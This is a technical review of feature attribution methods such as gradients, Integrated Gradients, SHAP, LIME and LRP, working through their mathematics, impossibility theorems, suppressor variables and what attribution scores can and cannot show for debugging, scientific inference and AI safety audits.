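# Feature attribution as evidence: what it shows for debugging, science and AI safety, and what it cannot establish

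## What feature attribution computes and what it is used for

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning methods that score each input of a model for its part in one of the model's outputs. A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. For instance, one model turns an X-ray into a probability of cancer, and another turns a loan application into a risk of default. A feature is one input to that function, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. "Attribution" can mean the method or the resulting scores. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap, often called a saliency map, in which the high-scoring pixels stand out.

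People want such scores because modern models are complex. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its weights show how much each feature counts. A deep network passes its inputs through many layers of sums with non-linear steps in between, so no single weight shows how much a feature counts. Attribution methods try to recover something like the linear model's weights, usually for one prediction at a time.

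Practitioners use feature attribution methods widely, but researchers have never agreed on what the scores should measure. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that each method computes some mathematical property of the model's function, and that treating this property as "importance" needs its own justification. Much of the dispute over attribution is about that step.

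### How the methods compute a score

Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x with features x₁, …, x_d. Most methods also need a second input to compare with, the baseline, written x′. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify it by the way people assign blame: to hold a cause responsible is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline stands in for "without". For an object recogniser the usual choice is a black image; for tabular data it may be the population average. Many methods then aim at completeness, the property that the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

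φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where φᵢ is the score of feature i.

The input gradient needs no baseline. It is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features are held fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked pixels by the magnitude of this gradient and interpreted the highest-ranked pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel. However, the gradient can be zero even when a feature has contributed a lot to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only feature and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

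Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in response, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives the feature its full score of 1. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, the computation takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

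SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. They "join" one after another in some order, each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins, and the Shapley value averages this credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S ranges over all sets of features that exclude i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, so the scores sum to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one. They proved that, within a broad class of additive methods and for a fixed meaning of "absent", only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the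 scores add up to the correct total, an absent feature has a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. An exact calculation needs up to 2^d evaluations of v, so software generally approximates it or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

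Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to copies z that are close to the original and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The weights of g are the scores. For text the features are words; for images they are superpixels, patches of adjoining similar pixels. That choice can hide things. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro": no patch, present or absent, accounts for its behaviour.

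Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works through the network's wiring instead. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and hand it back layer by layer. A neuron k with relevance Rₖ passes to its input i the share

Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and wᵢₖ the weight on its connection to k. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes as the share that biases and numerical stabilisers absorb. Bach and colleagues were candid that this defines a set of constraints with many solutions, and that conservation alone does not guarantee a meaningful one. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and two users of "LRP" may compute different things.

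The simplest procedure, occlusion, sets a feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. This is an intervention, which means changing an input (or an internal part of a model) and measuring the effect on the output. Researchers use occlusion both as an attribution method and as a check on other methods.

### One function, several answers

A two-feature model shows how much the methods can differ. Let f = x₁·x₂, with input (2, 3), where the output is 6, and baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0.

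| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 | Effect of a tiny change, per unit |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | Share of the rise along a straight line from the baseline |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 | Average effect of joining, over all orders |
| Setting one feature to zero | 6 | 6 | 12 | Loss when this feature alone goes |

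For the product x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the gradient is larger for x₁ because a small increase in x₁ is multiplied by 3, while a small increase in x₂ is multiplied by 2. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added, starting from zero. The first feature added contributes 0 because the other is still zero, and the second contributes 6, so each feature averages 3. Setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 6 to zero, so this method gives each feature a score of 6, and the scores sum to twice the output.

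All of these rows are correct. The first is useful for deciding which feature to change slightly, and the last for checking whether the output would hold if x₁ were removed. A developer who sees only "x₁: 3" can't tell which question the number can be used to answer.

The scores from the other two methods, LIME and LRP, depend on more choices. LIME fits a linear model to four copies of the input, and only the copy with both features switched on gives a non-zero output. If all four copies count equally, both scores are 3, and the linear model predicts 4.5 for the original input, where the true output is 6. As copies close to the original get more of the weight, both scores rise towards 6. LRP's basic formula does not apply here, because a product of two features is not a weighted sum. This limitation matters in transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they repeatedly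 multiply one input-dependent quantity by another. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes two ways to handle such products. One splits the relevance between both factors, and an even split gives (3, 3). The other treats one factor as a constant and assigns all the relevance to the other factor, which gives (0, 6) or (6, 0).

The baseline matters as much as the method. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients result to (0, 6), because x₁ no longer differs from its baseline value and the method attributes the whole change in output to x₂. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the same function at (1, 1) and conclude that both answers are valid, each for its own comparison. They also argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should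 publish those assumptions with it.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the product but can differ on other functions. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values give ½ to each input. Both results are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between them is somewhat subjective. Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so (1, 5) would also satisfy it in the product example.

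### Inputs, internal features and training examples

The same arithmetic can score quantities inside a network as well as its inputs. Conductance, for example, follows the same path as Integrated Gradients but assigns scores to the neurons of a chosen layer, and these scores also add up to the difference in output from the baseline. Attribution to internal features can show which parts of the computation carried an effect, but it doesn't show what those parts represent, so they still have to be interpreted in a way that words and pixels don't.

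In a separate field, training data attribution, researchers study which training examples shaped a model. They might find that a particular batch of X-rays led the model to react to a hospital's label. This report covers only how features contribute to a trained model's outputs.

### What people want the scores for

The first use is debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A list of high-scoring features with "patient ID" at the top would reveal that a model relied on this number. Accuracy figures would not, since the number predicts just as well in test data from the same source. For attribution to work here, the output must depend on the features that score high. It must also not depend heavily on features that score low, or the developer will approve a faulty model. Attribution cannot show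 that relying on a feature is a fault, so someone must already know that an identification number should not affect a diagnosis.

The second use is scientific insight. Researchers train a model to predict, say, which tumours respond to a drug, and then look at which genes score high. Lundberg and Lee list understanding of "the process being modeled" among the benefits of interpretation. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, distinguishes confirming existing knowledge from discovering new knowledge, and warns that the same workflow can produce false knowledge. The claim here is about the world, so the high-scoring genes must be associated with drug response among patients in general. If the aim is a new treatment, changing a gene's activity must also change the response.

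The third use is safety, which means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or aims their developers did not intend. An inspector might use attribution to investigate which words in a prompt triggered a dangerous answer, or whether a model behaves well for the wrong reason. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, mention the related hope of verifying that protected attributes such as race or gender do not influence decisions.

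Some of these questions can be answered with no more evidence than debugging requires, but approving a system based on its attributions requires much more. The inspector has to conclude that the system has no dangerous dependence, even on inputs nobody has tried. A local attribution describes one output on one input, and there are mathematical limits on how far anyone can extrapolate from it.

### Three meanings of "important"

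These uses employ one word in different senses, which an example from Zhou and colleagues helps distinguish. A developer trains a cancer detector on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its images, and a far larger share of its patients than of the hospital's have cancer. The timestamp is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task.

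"The timestamp is important" could mean three things. It could mean that the model responds to the timestamp, so erasing it changes the predicted probability. This is a fact about the function f, and one can test it without knowing anything about cancer. It could also mean that the timestamp is informative, or statistically associated with the target in the data. This is a fact about the X-rays, whether or not anyone trains a model on them. Finally, it could mean that the timestamp causes the outcome, which is false because erasing it doesn't change whether the patient has cancer.

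Any of the three can hold without the others. A detector might rely wholly on tissue and ignore the timestamp, even though the timestamp is informative. If someone draws a white border around randomly chosen X-rays, the border carries no information, but a badly fitted model may still respond to it. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. The behaviour is informative and a model may respond to it strongly, but treating the behaviour does not change the genes.

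An attribution is faithful if it correctly reports how the model uses its features. Faithfulness therefore concerns the first meaning, and a perfectly faithful attribution can still mislead a scientist who reads it in the second or third. Haufe and colleagues argue that faithfulness is not enough even for diagnosing a model. They seem right when the developer has to decide what to do with a suspicious feature, because that requires knowledge of the data. But a faithful attribution is enough if the developer only wants to know whether the detector reacts to the timestamp.

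Whether SHAP can credit a feature that the model ignores depends on how the software fills in absent features. The interventional version fills them in with values from the data, without regard to the features that are present. A feature that the model ignores then scores exactly zero, and in a linear model with weights βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, feature i scores βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). The observational version uses values that are likely given the features that are present, so a feature that the model ignores can earn credit because it correlates with one that the model uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the interventional version suits a rejected loan applicant who wants to know about the bank's model, while the observational version suits a biologist who wants to understand a disease and would like correlated genes to share the credit.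 The word "interventional" can mislead, because the intervention changes only the model's inputs and doesn't show what effect changing a patient would have.

### What would count as evidence

A sensible-looking heatmap is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. If it highlights the tumour, a radiologist will probably approve, but the model may have used the timestamp. Zhou and colleagues note that agreement with human judgement supports only plausibility, since people and models can reach the same answer in different ways. Deleting the top-scoring features and measuring how far the output falls is a better test, because it at least involves the model. But when either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, and the test wrongly marks it as useless. Deleting part of an image may also change the output simply because the model wasn't trained on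 images with missing parts.

For debugging, the cleanest evidence comes from defects that experimenters plant in a model, because the right answer is then known. They can count how often attribution points to the defect and how often it wrongly points to a shortcut that the model does not use. Finding the defect is only part of debugging, and *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) calls for studies of whether a method helps developers debug their models. A fair study would compare attribution with whatever else developers could do in the same time. For example, a developer who already suspects a feature such as a timestamp can check directly by comparing predictions with and without it. Attribution has most to offer on shortcuts that nobody has thought of, so tests on those deserve the most weight. Documented cases also count as evidence if someone confirmed the suspected fault with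 an intervention.

In scientific work, researchers can simulate data from a mechanism they specified and check whether the attribution recovers it. With real data, the high-scoring features should still be associated with the target in new samples. A causal claim also needs an experiment or a causal argument that does not rely on the attribution.

In safety work, how accurate attribution scores need to be depends on how they are used. Scores that only suggest where to look can be wrong quite often and still save time, as long as someone checks each lead with a quick intervention. But before an inspector approves a model because its attributions show no sign of harmful behaviour, someone must have measured how often the method misses known harmful behaviour in models and situations similar to those being inspected.

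## Mathematical limits on inferring a model's behaviour

People who read an attribution usually want to know something that the scores do not directly show. A rejected loan applicant sees a high score for "savings" and wonders whether saving a little more would help. A developer sees a low score for a timestamp and wonders whether the detector reacts to it at all. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; final version in PNAS, 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for a large group of popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a reader who uses the scores to answer such questions may do no better than guessing.

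To make "no better than guessing" precise, they treat the reader's reasoning as a hypothesis test. For the applicant's question, one hypothesis is that a slight increase in the feature raises the output, and the other is that it lowers the output. The reader uses a rule to choose between them from the scores. The rule's specificity is the probability that it picks "raises" when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it picks "lowers" when that is true. Each probability is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst.

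A reader who ignores the scores and guesses "lowers" at random with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1. For a rule that uses information from the scores, the two should total more than 1. By the theorem, no rule can achieve this if the attribution method is complete and linear and two further assumptions hold.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is x = 1, and we want to know how a model's output changes when x rises by 0.05. The four models below all output 0.5 at x = 1.

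| Model | Between 0 and 0.9 | From 0.9 onwards | Attribution at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stays at 0 | Rises with slope 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | Rises from 0 to 1 | Falls with slope 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | Falls from 0.5 to 0 | Rises with slope 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| D | Rises from 0 to 0.5 | Stays at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a single feature, every complete method must give the same score, which is the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0.

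Models A and B both get a score of 0.5, but the same small increase raises A's output by 0.25 and lowers B's by 0.25. If a rule returns "raises" with probability q whenever the score is 0.5, it is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities again add up to 1, whatever the value of q.

Model C is identical to A everywhere above 0.9, yet its attribution is zero because its output at 1 equals its output at the baseline. A developer who sets aside low-scoring features would set x aside, although changing it by 0.05 changes the output by 0.25. Model D's score is as high as A's, but its output does not change when x changes slightly. So the score cannot show whether the model responds to the feature near this input, let alone in which direction. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to both questions, which they call spurious-feature identification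 and algorithmic recourse (advice on what to change to get a different decision).

Each score correctly measures the effect of moving x from 0 to 1, which changes the output by 0.5 in models A, B and D and by 0 in C. But the scores can mislead someone who uses them to answer a question about x = 1.05.

### Why more features do not help

A whole list of scores carries no more information than one score. The reason is linearity, which means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated Gradients and the usual interventional version of SHAP are both linear, and both give zero to a feature that a model ignores.

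Take any model f and an input x. For each feature j, add to f a correction hⱼ(xⱼ) that is zero for values near the input and equals some number cⱼ at the baseline. Near x the corrected model behaves exactly as f did. But completeness gives the correction, considered as a model of its own, the score

hⱼ(xⱼ) − hⱼ(x′ⱼ) = 0 − cⱼ = −cⱼ

and linearity adds this to the score that feature j had before. Since cⱼ can be any number, one can move every score to any value without touching the model's behaviour near x. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore end up with identical lists of scores.

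The construction uses both assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the reader cares about, to leave room for the correction. When the baseline is a population, as is common with SHAP, enough of the population must lie outside. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain the corrected ones. Piecewise linear functions are sufficient, and neural networks produce those easily. Linear models are too restricted because they cannot bend between the baseline and the input.

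Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once, and Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give much the same summary in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The theorem is about methods that have both properties, and having them does not make the scores a guide to local behaviour. The mistaken reading would instead lead a user to look for the method that gives up the least important property. Elsewhere in their paper, Méloux and colleagues come much closer to the theorem when they trace many failures of interpretability to non-identifiability, which in statistics means that several different answers fit the same observations, as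 with Models A and B.

*Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, a medical paper that uses SHAP, explains a positive attribution as meaning that the feature "generally increases the output of the model". This is correct if it means that the patient's value, compared with typical values, raised the predicted risk. But a doctor could easily take it to mean that a higher value would give a higher prediction. The theorem undermines that inference, which can fail even in a linear model. If the feature has a weight of 2 and a population average of 3, a patient whose value is 1 gets an attribution of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, although the output rises with the feature. Anyone who knows the average can recover the weight here by dividing −4 by the patient's difference from the average, −2, but in a nonlinear model the same division gives only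 an average slope between baseline and input.

### Gradients and the size of the change

The theorem does not cover the input gradient, which is not complete. Corrections far from x leave the gradient unchanged. At x = 1 it is 5 for models A and C, −5 for B and 0 for D. In all four models it correctly predicts the effect of adding 0.05. Whenever the gradient isn't zero, it gives the direction in which the output moves for a small enough change in the input.

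However, how small the step must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient. Suppose a fifth model also outputs 0.5 at x = 1, rises with slope 5 until x = 1.01 and then falls with slope 5. The gradient at x = 1 is still 5, which predicts an output of 0.75 at x = 1.05, but the true output is 0.35. For any step size fixed in advance, there is a model that reverses direction before the step is complete, so over a rich class of models the gradient can also mislead in the worst case.

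A complete method can also become local if the user moves its baseline. With a baseline of 0.95 instead of 0, the scores are 0.25 for A and C, −0.25 for B and 0 for D, which all match what happens at 1.05. The theorem's assumption fails because the baseline is now inside the neighbourhood of interest. This is consistent with *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, which shows that eight methods, including LIME, occlusion, gradients and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple function to the model and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. A user who wants to know about small changes should therefore pick a method with a small neighbourhood. The black image usually used as a baseline, by contrast, is far from almost any photograph.

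### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem establishes that misleading models exist within a class, but not that training produces them. Models A to D are hand-drawn, and a network trained on real data might well be smoother, or at least bend in more regular ways. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the structure imposed by training might help in practice. The theorem does show that SHAP's good axioms don't guarantee that its scores reveal local behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do so for a given kind of network.

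Averaging over a family of models is a partial step away from the worst case. Take f(t) = at + bt², with a and b drawn independently from the same normal distribution, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The attribution is a + b and the slope at the input is a + 2b, and their signs are opposite only about 10% of the time. Replacing t² with t¹⁰⁰ leaves the attribution at a + b but changes the slope to a + 100b, and the signs are then opposite about 25% of the time. The percentage depends heavily on the family, and neither family represents a trained network well.

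*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also reports experiments on trained networks. For each method, they compare what a reader would infer from the scores with what the network does when its inputs change. The results are shown as ROC curves, which plot how often a rule correctly detects a behaviour against how often it reports the behaviour wrongly, as the threshold on the score varies. Guessing produces a diagonal line. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing, and running the model on changed inputs could outperform them. The paper gives no summary figures for the curves, so it's hard to say how large the shortfall was on average. The results suggest that the theorem is relevant to networks trained in the ordinary way, as well as to functions constructed by hand.

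Other results are more mixed, and much of the variation depends on the size and type of the change to the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reports the most favourable result. It compares gradient-based attributions in trained transformers with the average effect of shifting each input by one standard deviation, and finds a strong correlation, especially when the underlying relationships are linear. One standard deviation is more than a tiny change, so these networks must have been fairly regular over that range. They were also learning data with a known structure, which probably makes regular behaviour more likely than in an image classifier, for example.

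Recent tests on language models concern internal features rather than words. Researchers obtain these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They can then change one feature and see how the output changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds that gradient-based attribution closely predicts the effects of very small changes. When the researchers scaled the change to the largest activity observed for that feature, the attribution still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that scale it became unreliable, and in most cases the measured effect per unit of change differed from the attribution by more than half. One would expect this of a gradient on a curved function, and the results roughly indicate how large a change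 must be before the curvature matters.

Results for complete methods are weaker. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for 116 internal features of a language model, computed on small classifiers that read those features, with the effect of pushing each feature up or down in the language model itself. SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network, and Integrated Gradients did about equally well. The paper calls these correlations moderate, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Correlations with the direction of the effect ranged from −0.16 to −0.05, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The linear classifier's weights did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

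The arithmetic of the surgical example may explain part of the mismatch. In a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score changes sign depending on whether the feature is above or below average, while the effect of increasing the feature stays the same. The scores could therefore be unreliable about the direction of an effect but still carry some information about its size. The experiment does not isolate this cause, though, and some of the mismatch may come from the classifier rather than from SHAP, because the classifier and the language model are different functions.

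*FlyHack* (2026) examines the choice of baseline in a visual model whose wiring follows a map of a fly's neural connections. It scores connections, then checks the scores by setting a connection to zero, replacing it with an average or replacing it with its value for a different input, treating these as three separate causal questions. The attributions ranked the most important connections highly with every baseline, but the sizes of the scores matched the measured effects only for the type of replacement that the attribution was built around. In this model, the choice of baseline therefore matters much more for predicting an effect than for making a shortlist of connections to investigate.

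### Assumptions that would restore the inference

If experiments can't cover every model, a condition that can be checked for a given model would help. The obvious candidate is a limit, β, on how much the gradient can change per unit change in x. Increasing a single feature with gradient g by δ then changes the output by gδ, with an error of at most βδ²/2. If g = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the output is certain to rise as long as β is below 20.

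Now suppose the reader has an attribution of 0.5 instead, with the baseline one unit away. The score equals the average slope over the whole path, and the slope may have been falling all the way along it. The worst case is a steady fall, and then the step is certain to raise the output only if

β < 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

A value of 0.5 therefore requires a limit about twenty times stricter when it comes from a distant baseline than when it is a gradient. A function that satisfies the stricter limit is close to a straight line over the whole path, so hardly anyone would need an attribution method to understand it.

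Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop this point into a general theory in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the class of functions the model could be, given what the reader already knows, and ask whether an explanation makes that class simpler. They measure simplicity using Rademacher complexity, which is how well functions in a class can fit random labels. An explanation may rule out some functions, but if the remaining ones can fit random labels as well as before, the reader has learned almost nothing about what the model does on other inputs.

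By this standard, knowing the gradient does not narrow down the possibilities when the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes a function that fits the random labels and alters it in a tiny region around the input, so that it has the required gradient there and fits the labels just as well. A limit on the size of the gradient does not prevent this. One also needs a limit on how fast the gradient changes, like β above, and then the gradient narrows down the possibilities.

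The result for SHAP is more surprising, since SHAP draws on the model's behaviour across the whole dataset. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP scores don't narrow down the model's possible behaviour if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The scores at an input depend on the model's average output and on its values at points that share at least one coordinate with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other points by enclosing them in tiny boxes, without changing those values, and it can still have any average. If the depth has a fixed limit, the tree can't make enough boxes to do this, and SHAP scores do narrow down the possibilities.

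Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation changes only slowly in a stated region around the input. This seems too strong as a judgment of practice. Their argument treats every function in the class as a real possibility, but someone who has tested many networks of one kind has reason to think some functions much more likely than others. Their positive results are also modest, because they show only that an explanation narrows the class, not that it narrows it enough to be useful. But their burden of proof is reasonable for an audit. A bank that gives a regulator only SHAP scores has given no reason to expect similar behaviour for the next applicant.

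Stability is probably the more practical of the two conditions, since a developer can compute gradients at many points near an input and report how much they vary. This check would catch models whose gradients change often near the input. It could miss a single sharp change between the sampled points, so it supports a guarantee only when combined with a mathematical limit on the network.

### Querying the model directly

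Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, which is to state the question exactly and then run the model on inputs that answer it. For the four models in the table, this means evaluating the model at 1.05 and comparing the result with 0.5. This takes one extra evaluation and answers the question without any assumption about smoothness. Integrated Gradients needs many gradient evaluations, and the score it produces doesn't answer the question.

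A precise question also gives "faithful" a precise meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. One of its two conditions is that the scores predict those interventions' effects within the tolerance. Under this condition, model A's score of 0.5 is perfectly faithful if the intervention is to set x to zero. If the intervention is to add 0.05 to x, the gradient is faithful and the score of 0.5 is not.

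Broad questions take many queries to answer. The applicant may want to know whether any combination of small changes to ten features would reverse the decision, and such combinations may be rare. If they cover half the range of each feature, they fill only 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 of the neighbourhood, and about 4,700 random trials give a 99% chance of finding at least one. With twenty features, the number is about 4.8 million. To estimate how common such combinations are, a user needs more than one hit. For ten features, getting twenty hits would take about 20 × 1,024 trials on average, or roughly 20,000, and that number also doubles with each feature added. A credit model can be run 20,000 times quickly, but no computer could carry out the equivalent search for an image with 150,000 inputs.

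Attribution might still be useful here for deciding which few features to query. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work either, because model C's feature would never be on the shortlist. The rankings in *FlyHack* suggest that shortlists can still be good in practice, and a user can measure how good by also querying a random sample of low-scoring features.

Outsiders may have to take a provider's explanations of its model on trust. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of users pooling what they know, who can see a model's decisions and the explanations that came with them. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed to check that the two are consistent, and this number can be enormous when there are many features. More local explanations each apply to fewer other cases, which makes it harder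 to catch a provider who makes them up. An auditor who can choose the inputs can instead test the behaviour of interest directly.

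## Mathematical limits on inferring facts about the data and the world

Running a model on chosen inputs can establish how the model behaves, but not what that behaviour implies about the data, because that also depends on how the features relate to the target and to each other.

### A useful feature that carries no information

Suppose a sensor is meant to detect a signal y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sensor also picks up interference d, drawn from a standard normal distribution, so it records x₁ = y + d. A second sensor records only the interference, x₂ = d. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use a set-up of this kind in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* to work out how attribution methods score x₂.

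x₂ alone can't predict y, because the interference is unrelated to the signal. The sign of x₁ predicts y correctly about 84% of the time. The model f = x₁ − x₂ is always correct, because (y + d) − d = y. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because it is unrelated to the target on its own but helps a model remove noise from another feature.

When y = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP both give +3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. These scores are faithful and add up to the output of 1. But x₂ has the same distribution whether y is +1 or −1, so the −2 doesn't show that high values of x₂ go with y = −1.

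Looking only at the top of the ranking doesn't help, because the uninformative feature can come first. When y = 1 and d = −2, the contributions are −1 for x₁ and +2 for x₂. A deletion test doesn't expose the problem either, because the model's accuracy does depend on x₂. Setting x₂ to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%, and shuffling x₂ between examples lowers it to 76%, because the model then subtracts the wrong interference.

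Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for a more general version, in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues give the realistic example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusually high. Age therefore gets a non-zero score, and a careless reader concludes that the disease is related to age.

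It's unclear how often this matters. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs a lot between fields. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied photographs in which a watermark lying across an object could act as a suppressor. They found that the watermark's attribution score depended far more on how conspicuous it was than on its statistical role.

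### Should a suppressor score zero?

Wilming, Haufe and their co-authors propose requiring the statistical association property, which would rule out such scores. A method has this property if every feature with a non-zero score is statistically associated with the target. A method with this property may still give an informative feature a score of zero.

Haufe and colleagues argue that all the main uses of attribution depend on this property. A scientist looking for variables related to a disease would waste effort on age in the example above. For debugging, they consider a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict how well people will work. But if an entrance test disadvantages women, the model may instead be using sex to correct the test score, as x₂ corrects x₁. Deleting the attribute would then make the predictions depend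 more on sex, because the model could no longer correct for the test's bias. The attribution score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a developer who relies on it may make the model worse.

A few methods do give x₂ a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which in the sensor example is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. It succeeds because it uses the data as well as the model.

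However, x₂ does carry information about y once x₁ is known. If x₁ = −1, the probability that y = 1 is only 12%, but learning that x₂ = −2 raises it to 100%. *Scrutinizing XAI* itself acknowledges that a suppressor depends on the target given the other features. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) treat a feature's association with the target on its own and its association given the other features as answers to different questions. A doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or whether measuring one more biomarker would improve a prediction that already uses all the others. They point out that no single importance score can answer both questions. According to *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for measuring importance, the second is much harder to answer from data.

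On this view, the score of −2 is wrong only as an answer to the first question. An engineer who maintains the sensors needs to know that the model relies on x₂. If the second sensor fails and reads zero when x₁ = −1 and y = 1, the prediction changes from right to wrong. A method that gave x₂ a score of zero would hide this risk.

The property also requires a score of zero for features that predict the target only in combination. For example, let y be 1 if two fair coin tosses differ and 0 if they match. Each toss alone is independent of y, but together they determine it, so both must score zero. If the model's output is 1 and the average output is ½, completeness requires the scores to add up to ½, so no method can satisfy both requirements here. SHAP gives each toss ¼. Haufe and colleagues list finding genes that affect a disease through a complex interaction as one use of attribution, but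 their property would exclude such genes if none were associated with the disease on its own.

However, a feature can also get a non-zero score when it carries no information about the target, even given the other features. Ewald and colleagues describe a model f = x₁ − x₂ in which x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and neither is informative about the target, alone or together with the other. On real data the model's output is always zero. Yet if both inputs are 2, interventional SHAP gives them scores of +2 and −2, and shuffling one of them raises the model's squared error from 1 to 3. Both methods get these scores by evaluating the model on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur in the data.

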